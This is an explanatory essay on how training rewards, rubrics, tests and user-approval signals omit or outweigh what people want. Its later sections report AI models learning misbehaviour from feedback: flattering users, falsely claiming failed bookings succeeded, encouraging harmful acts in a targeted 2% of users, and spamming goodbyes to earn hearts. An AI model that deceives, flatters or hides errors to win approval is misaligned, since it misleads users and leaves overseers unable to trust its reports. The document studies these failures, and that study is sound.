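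Developers often leave requirements out of a language model's prompt because they expect the model to use common sense. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. GPT-4o extracted some from existing prompts and proposed others by anticipating failures or studying the mistakes of smaller models. The researchers kept only requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each test prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten, so the researchers could compare how often models met the same requirement when it was stated and when it was omitted.

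In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models guessed format requirements, such as starting with a summary, far more often (70.7%) than conditional ones, such as warning about the weather (22.9%). Developers can also easily overlook conditional requirements, because most test conversations don't trigger them. For example, a developer who tests the travel assistant only on domestic trips won't see it fail to mention a visa. Models could guess 65.2% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts, so developers seem to write many instructions for things that models would do anyway.

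The guesses were also unstable. The rate at which a model met an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as the rate for a stated one. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost double the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to write text that readers could skim. A developer who never wrote that requirement down would probably have no test for it.

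Stating every requirement is not a good solution. Models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt contained only one, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3, a smaller open model, met 79.7%. Yang and colleagues got better results by searching for the best subset to state, which raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The search still requires a test for every requirement, including those left out of the prompt.

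These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest of the three in the guessing experiment guessed the most requirements, so current models may do better. Their guesses may still be unstable, since each new version can behave differently. The 41.1% may also be too high, because the list contains only requirements that developers or GPT-4o had thought of, and others may be harder to guess.

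### Comparing two answers

People who can't describe a quality may still recognise it when they compare an answer that has it with one that lacks it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use this idea to extend a rubric during training, with a language model making the comparisons. For each question, they pair eight answers from the model in training with eight from a control, which is either the starting model or the version from the previous step. The comparing model is given the question, both answers and the existing rubric, and it turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds these criteria to the rubric and calculates the reward from the longer list.

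In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers include this and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. Comparing the two could produce a new criterion that rewards mentioning the specificity. If it were worth 3 points, the first answer would keep its score of 1 and the second would drop to 9/12, or 0.75.

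This can go wrong, as in the example, where the new criterion would reward a false statement because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The comparing model detects that the answers differ, but judging which difference is an improvement requires some knowledge of chemistry.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the error in each training update. They assume that the true reward is the total weight of all the criteria an answer meets, including those the rubric omits. The error is then at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the model. If two criteria are missing, with weights 3 and 2, finding the first lowers the bound by 60%. This assumes that the new criterion is genuine and has the right weight, and the limewater criterion would not meet that condition.

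They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with human-written rubrics, then tested whether extra criteria helped. The table shows results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. The last column adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training reward | Win rate (%) | Adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
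| Human rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from comparisons (two versions) | 54.0–55.0 | 30.4–31.5 |

Comparing answers produced better criteria than looking at them one at a time. But the human rubric gave a 16-point gain over the starting model before adjusting for length and none after, so most of that gain seems to have come from length. The criteria from comparisons gave a useful but modest gain of two or three points after the adjustment.

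The comparing model may also draw new criteria only from differences between the two answers, not from its own knowledge. If neither answer mentions visas, it can't add a criterion for them, even though travellers need that information. The method can also make an existing bias worse. For a chemistry question whose human rubric already had twenty criteria, one version of the method added thirteen more. One of these required a concise answer, while most of the others required additional content, such as a purification method and an economic analysis.

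Comparisons can also recover the weights an evaluator gives to qualities already on a list. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) does this with the judgements of 80 evaluators. Suppose the only qualities are accuracy and brevity, with weights that add up to 1. If an evaluator prefers an answer that is one point more accurate and two points less brief, accuracy must have a weight of at least 2/3. Further comparisons can narrow the range. Sometimes no weights fit all of an evaluator's choices. This may mean that a quality is missing from the list, but the evaluator may also be inconsistent or may not combine the qualities by adding them up. The paper finds that even weights that fit need a separate check against people's overall judgements.

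### Asking before acting

An assistant can also ask the user about details that the request leaves open. Before planning the week in China, for example, it could ask which passport the traveller holds. This works well for requirements that people take for granted, because they can easily answer a question about something they would never have thought to mention.

The assistant first has to notice that something is missing, and Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which language models often failed to detect ambiguity. Models may also respond to an incomplete request by hedging or refusing instead of asking for the missing information, according to earlier work that *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) summarises.

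Questions also take the user's time. If a question takes thirty seconds and has a 5% chance of saving the traveller an hour, it saves three minutes on average and is worth asking. Twenty questions with a 0.5% chance each would take ten minutes and save only six on average. A reward for tickets closed per dollar discourages even the useful question, since asking it adds words and delays closing the ticket.

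### Treating the reward as evidence

A system can also be cautious about requirements that its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and avoiding grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward does not penalise.

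The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w is a list of the true weights and φ is the list of average features of the behaviour that a proxy produces there, such as time spent on grass, then

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ).

The product w·φ is the true value of that behaviour, and β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely values of w from the proxy. Because the training environment had no lava, the behaviour there would have been the same whatever the true weight on lava. The proxy therefore provides no evidence about that weight, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was before.

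The robot must then act on this uncertainty. Suppose it loses one point per step, a direct route takes four steps and crosses one patch of lava, and a detour takes seven steps. The robot assigns equal probability to three values for crossing the lava: −10, 0 and +5. The direct route is then worth −14, −4 or +1, and the detour is always worth −7. A robot that reads the proxy literally gives lava a value of 0 and drives through it. So does a robot that maximises the average, because the direct route averages about −5.7, which is better than −7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

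In simulated maps, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when the designer had provided no way to recognise lava. The maps were small grids, and the rewards were simple weighted sums. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every patch as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

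A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold in its path. The authors therefore expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system asks about the situations where it is most uncertain. An assistant could choose its questions this way, but it must represent the missing quality in some form before it can be uncertain about it.

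Inverse reward design suits cases the designer has not encountered, but it can mislead in familiar cases where she left out something she took for granted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and chooses a proxy that approximately optimises it in training. If the training map had contained lava and the robot had driven through it under her proxy, the method would therefore treat this as evidence that she did not mind. Similarly, if a company tests its assistant, gets rude replies and keeps the ticket count as its reward, the method would infer that the company does not care about courtesy.

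### Preferences in the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, look for evidence in what people have already done. They note that people easily forget to state preferences that their surroundings already satisfy, which are much like Kano's must-be qualities. If Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase on the way, the robot can still see that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room.

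The robot considers rewards that Alice might have been following. For each one, it calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room in its present state, and it chooses the reward that makes this state most likely. It then adds this inferred reward to the one she specified, with a factor that sets the balance between them. As a simplified example, suppose someone who does not care about the vase would have a 50% chance of breaking it each time they crossed the room. The chance of the vase surviving five crossings would be 1/32, or about 3%. If the robot began with even odds and found the vase intact after five crossings, it should now be 97% confident that Alice cares about the vase.

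This method can distinguish changes that people want from changes they don't. In one simulation, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and later put in the other battery. Penalties on side effects discouraged the robot from using the battery, and it let the train stop when the specified reward omitted the train. In another simulation, the specified reward was zero, but a basket with two apples in it led the robot to harvest more. Shah and colleagues are not sure this is desirable, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

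The evidence disappears if people's actions would have left no trace. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would take, it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot inferred almost nothing and broke it. An untouched carpet can be informative because crossing it would have left footprints. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is unmarked, people must have deliberately walked around it.

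The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If she has had only a few minutes, two apples in the basket suggest that she wants apples, but if she has had all day, they suggest that she hardly cares about them. The method would also miss preferences for things that people value but did not work to bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

The original experiments used small grids whose rules the robot knew, with features that the researchers wrote by hand. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a specific skill in simulated robots from a single state. Simulated robots are still very different from a support department, but a company's past replies or a program's existing code also contain evidence of what people wanted, such as a polite tone or a consistent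 style.

### Review by the people who must live with the code

Someone who will have to use or maintain the work can apply requirements without first listing them. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study in which it asked project maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, whether they would accept code that AI agents had written and that had already passed its tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from twelve open-source projects, which runs automated tests on each proposed change.

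Four maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, covering 95 of the problems. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted each change or requested revisions, gave a reason and estimated how close it was to acceptable.

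METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 of these changes, from 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change.

Maintainers are not always consistent either, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 35 points below it without the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after the adjustment.

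The correction is reasonable but imprecise, because it rests on only 47 changes and METR's error estimates leave out this source of uncertainty. If the true acceptance rate for human changes were anywhere between 54% and 80%, the average gap would still be roughly 15 to 30 points. The finding that maintainers' acceptance improved more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, is much weaker. It was significant only at the 10% level, and the difference shrank when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

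The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they did not properly fix the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the last is clearly an omitted quality, because tidier code would get the same test results. A change that passes the tests without fixing the problem shows that the tests measure correctness badly. So the 24-point gap combines two kinds of misspecification and can't be attributed entirely to omission.

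The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 4 Opus's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its rejected changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. A test score alone would not distinguish these kinds of progress.

METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. It does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. Newer models may also do better. The agents could see each project's conventions in its existing code, so some of the unstated requirements were available to them. Maintainers could not run the projects' normal automated checks, which may have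 made them more cautious, but METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Review also takes far more effort than running tests, and reviewers can quickly fall behind, as they did at the software company that doubled its output. Even a careful maintainer can judge only what is visible before the code goes into use.

### Tests that require what nobody asked for

A benchmark can also have the opposite flaw, rewarding something the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks come from past changes to software projects, and a solution must pass tests the model does not see.

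An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these in more detail, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use it.

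Some tests enforced implementation details that the instructions did not specify, so they rejected many working solutions. In other tasks, the tests enforced a requirement that the instructions omitted and a model could not reasonably infer. To separate these cases from ordinary ambiguity, the investigating agents could study nearby code and the project's conventions, much as Shah's robot looks at the vase. Other tasks had misleading instructions, or tests that covered too little and passed incomplete solutions.

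OpenAI attributes these faults to the origin of the tasks. Developers had often discussed a change at length before they merged it, and they wrote the tests to check that change. Someone who had followed the discussion would know the requirements, but a model given only the final description would not. If the tests demand a detail that users don't care about, such as the name of an internal function, the reward includes something irrelevant, which industrial psychologists call contamination. If the detail does matter to users, it belongs in the reward and the fault lies in the instructions.

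Errors in opposite directions can offset each other in a total score. If tests wrongly reject ten good solutions and wrongly accept ten bad ones, the pass rate is correct even though twenty results are wrong.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, the other 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault for about 69 of the broken tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks where the main fault was something else, such as a hidden requirement or a misleading instruction. The models may have guessed what the tests required or seen the original solutions in their training data, or the engineers may have been too strict about what a model could infer. Developers who train on such tasks would reward lucky guesses and recalled solutions as if they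 were programming skill.

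## User approval as a reward, and tests that shared its blind spot

Instructions, rubrics and tests can include only the requirements somebody has thought of. A company could try to avoid this limit by rewarding whatever its users like. Chatbots commonly have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a reward model can learn to predict which replies will get a thumbs-up. Nobody has to list the qualities that matter, because users apply their own standards when they click.

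But a click reflects only what the user knows and feels at that moment. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way may click thumbs-up, then find days later that it hasn't arrived. A false promise gets the same approval as a true one with the same wording, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the promise is true.

A fault can also raise approval. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic replies raised people's ratings of response quality by 0.38 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.51. They also raised people's confidence that they were in the right by 1.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair a conflict by 0.53. A company that rewarded ratings or return visits would therefore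 have favoured the sycophantic replies.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly found that, in real use, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The study compared different conversations, so it doesn't prove that the harmful replies caused the good ratings, but a model trained on those ratings could still learn to give such replies.

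### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gives much more detail.

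OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval. The weights given to these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

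Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks, including an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds some details from current and former employees.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
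| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, also high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some felt that it was slightly off |

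None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but they were not yet part of the launch process. The testers had subjective concerns about the update, but its scores were good. OpenAI launched it, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The two sources differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than a vague feeling.

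The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. Users complained at once about unearned flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the earlier version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to follow later that day.

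OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with behaviour, such as deception and personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more influence, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

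### What a test has to depend on

A test can reveal a fault only if its result changes when the fault gets worse. A model can flatter its users more without doing worse at mathematics, so a mathematics score doesn't measure flattery. Neither does a safety evaluation that checks whether a malicious user can get dangerous instructions. If OpenAI had run more tests of this kind, it would have seen more good results without learning anything more about sycophancy.

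The A/B test had a different weakness, because sycophancy did affect its result. Suppose the old version gets a thumbs-up on 70% of rated replies. The new version's better coding adds 2 points and its increased flattery adds 5, but a few users dislike the flattery, which subtracts 1. The A/B test shows a rise from 70% to 76%, so the company concludes that the product is better. Testing ten times as many users would measure the 76% more precisely but still wouldn't show how much of the gain came from flattery.

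A test can expose an omitted quality only if the score worsens when that quality does and gains elsewhere don't hide the change. An A/B test scored on approval fails the first condition for any fault that people enjoy. The rise in approval can still be useful if someone investigates the cause, for instance by reading a sample of the replies users preferred.

OpenAI also used the A/B test to choose between versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidates, narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety scores, and saw one stand out when users tried them. Selecting a version this way is optimisation in the loose sense used here, so approval influenced the result twice, first in training and then in selection.

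### Was honesty omitted or outweighed?

If OpenAI's account is correct, the training reward did not omit honesty, because the primary signal discouraged sycophancy. The new thumbs signal, however, favoured sycophantic replies. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the honest reply scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66. With 30%, the scores are 0.68 and 0.69, and training starts to favour flattery. Several changes that each looked harmless may have combined to tip the balance in the same way.

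So honesty was outweighed in training. The automated launch tests came much closer to omitting it, since none of them measured sycophancy directly. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI called this causal explanation its "early assessment", and neither account reports an experiment that would confirm it, such as training the same update again without the thumbs signal. The new signal also may not explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries take to include the March one. If OpenAI added the extra signal only in April, something else made the March version sycophantic. Earlier use of feedback is one possibility, since OpenAI's first account describes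 thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings, and that this model was probably too easy to exploit. In his view, training on several rewards always improves the simplest one. If so, a signal can have more influence than its nominal weight suggests.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training increases agreement with a user's false belief. They consider the standard objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r is the reward of a reply and β is the strength of optimisation, training increases agreement exactly when

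E[exp(βr) | reply agrees] > E[exp(βr) | reply corrects],

where both averages are over the starting model's replies to the same prompt. Suppose the starting model agrees with a certain mistake 40% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.5 more than every correction. With β = 2, agreement rises to 64%, and with β = 4 to 83%. If corrections score higher, the same training reduces agreement. And if the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake, moderate training has little to amplify.

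To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

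Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person who wrote the prompt always judges the answer. Lambert quotes the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman, who suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person does both. A rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues make the same conjecture but have not tested it.

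### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers had run controlled experiments with simulated users before OpenAI's update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. Each round of training made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely, and the updated model then held new conversations.

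The experiments covered therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. In the travel task, the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk people out of the trip. In the therapy chats, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and Williams and colleagues found similar ones in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

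In a further experiment on therapy chats, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Overall approval would hardly reveal this. Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary users approve of good advice 90% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% approve of good advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone good advice earns 88.8% approval. Giving the vulnerable users harmful encouragement instead raises that to 90%, which looks like a small improvement.

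Standard benchmarks did not reveal it either. After training in which every user could be exploited, scores for sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed. When only 2% of therapy users could be exploited, the scores matched the original model's. These benchmarks were not used in training, and two of the three measured sycophancy, but their prompts did not resemble the conversations in which the model misbehaved.

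The researchers designed these situations so that misleading users would be rewarded, and they used language models as the users. The results therefore show that training can produce such strategies when they earn approval, but not how many real users would reward them.

### Hearts from real users

Meta ran a less extreme version with the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They trained a model to predict hearts and added its prediction to two existing rewards, helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They then compared three versions of the chatbot in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version.

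| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both trained versions therefore learned to say goodbye, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, yet anyone judging by hearts alone would have preferred it. The rise at the lower weight is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%.

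Han and colleagues describe helpfulness as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in its score. They noticed the fall only because they measured helpfulness separately, and they noticed the goodbyes because they read the replies.

### Feedback as reward and as check

The same study shows why a company can't easily use one signal for both purposes. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted number of hearts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts when users tried them. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the prediction, along with other checks, to decide which versions to release. However, none of those ten versions had been optimised directly for hearts, so more hearts might well have meant better replies. A version trained to earn hearts might get them by saying goodbye more often. The prediction can then still forecast hearts correctly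 while becoming weaker evidence that the chatbot has improved.

Feedback contains information that rubrics lack. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If a company leaves feedback out of training, the model can't learn from it directly. But if the company trains on it, the model may learn to prevent the thumbs-down without fixing the problem, like the booking assistant that hid the error, and the company then loses a warning. Asking for feedback after people have seen the consequences improves the signal but does not remove this dilemma.

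One remedy is to keep some signals out of training and use them only as checks. The medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues supports this, since judges who had no rubric and no part in training found losses that the rubric score missed. But the benchmarks used by Williams and colleagues were also outside the training and missed the harm, so a separate check must also depend on the quality the reward omits.

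Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. Most of them work at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. They trained a model to predict how users would react to a reply, for example by agreeing, complaining or coming back days later. They then used these predictions to choose between candidate replies in 1,500 simulated conversations. They used a second, independently trained model to predict from each finished conversation whether the user would return.

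When the chatbot chose replies only for how much users would agree, the independent model predicted 95% of the gain in user returns that it predicted for the researchers' full mix of 26 signals. The difference appeared in the simulated users' messages, which were shorter and showed fewer signs of distress when the chatbot chose replies for agreement and similar reactions. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as people disclosing less, not feeling better. The independent model did not detect the change, despite its separate training, because it measured only whether users returned.

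### Mixing rewards

Another response is to combine approval with other rewards that limit its failures. Zhu and colleagues found that each narrow reward failed in its own way. Rewarding long user messages, for example, increased distress and rumination. Of the rewards they tried, only the 26-signal mix raised positive feelings and appreciation while leaving negative feelings and distress statistically unchanged. In an A/B test with real users, a model trained on this mix also improved retention. This is good evidence that a broad mix can avoid known failures, though the study didn't measure whether users' depression improved.

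When Zhu and colleagues trained a model directly on the mix with reinforcement learning, instead of using it to choose among existing replies, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Users agreed less and disengaged more, even though the mix rewarded agreement and penalised disengagement. A reward that works for choosing replies may therefore be unsafe for training.

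Other attempts at mixing did worse. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. OpenAI's update also mixed rewards, and the weights turned out to be wrong.

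A more targeted option is to subtract a penalty when a reply agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.5 would bring agreement back to exactly 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in this agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. They didn't test this in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when used to choose among replies. The penalty needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and a model trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways the program misses. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for replies that are already helpful enough, but they haven't tried it.

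### Letting testers block a launch

OpenAI's promise to let qualitative concerns stop a launch is based on a single case in which the testers were right. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. It follows from the principle above that the testers had an advantage, because they could object to any quality they noticed, whether or not anyone had made a metric for it.

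Lambert is more sympathetic to the decision. He writes that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that it is natural for researchers to trust what they can measure. He also says the update may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

How much power testers should have depends on how often they object to updates that are fine, and OpenAI has not published that figure. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers object to 8 of those and to 18 of the other 90. Fewer than a third of their objections would be correct. Blocking every update they object to would still be worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than 2.25 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. That seems likely for a product with 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI reported at the time.

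Commercial pressure favors more validating models. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

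## Qualities that show only after use

Some qualities of a chatbot's replies depend on what happens to the customer afterwards. Someone who tests the chatbot for an afternoon can notice flattery, but won't learn whether a refund it promises arrives, because the test has no real customer who is owed one.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished "search qualities", which a buyer can determine by inspecting a product before buying it, from "experience qualities", which inspection can't reveal. The style of a dress is a search quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give wine as an example of something people can judge only after buying or drinking it.

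Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added "credence" goods, whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after using them. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe in their review, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), that the customer's worry about unnecessary work remains after the repair is done and paid for. Emons (1997) points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work just as well whether the old ones were faulty or replaced too early. A bad result can also mislead, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

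Acting on a support assistant's reply is the equivalent of buying a product. The table sorts some of the assistant's qualities by what an ordinary customer can observe.

| Quality | Class | What the customer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | Search | The wording of the reply |
| Correct refund deadline | Experience | Whether the company accepts the claim |
| Lasting solution | Experience | Whether the problem comes back |
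| Full compensation under the company's rules | Credence | The amount paid, but not the amount owed |
| Recommending a new device only if a repair would fail | Credence | That the new device works |

A quality's class depends on who is judging it. A support worker who knows the refund rules can check the deadline by reading the reply, and can see that a customer who got $30 should have got $50. For this worker, the deadline and the refund amount are both search qualities. It is harder to judge whether a solution will last, because even an expert may have to wait to find out.

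### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

Some qualities of an experience take months to show because users have to change first. People who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads, an effect Google's search team calls "ads blindness". An A/B test that lasts a few days ends before this happens. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the team measured the effect.

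Running the test for longer is necessary but isn't enough. Over three months, the season and other updates to the system also affect the number of clicks, and these effects can be larger than the effect of users' new habits. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for these effects with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

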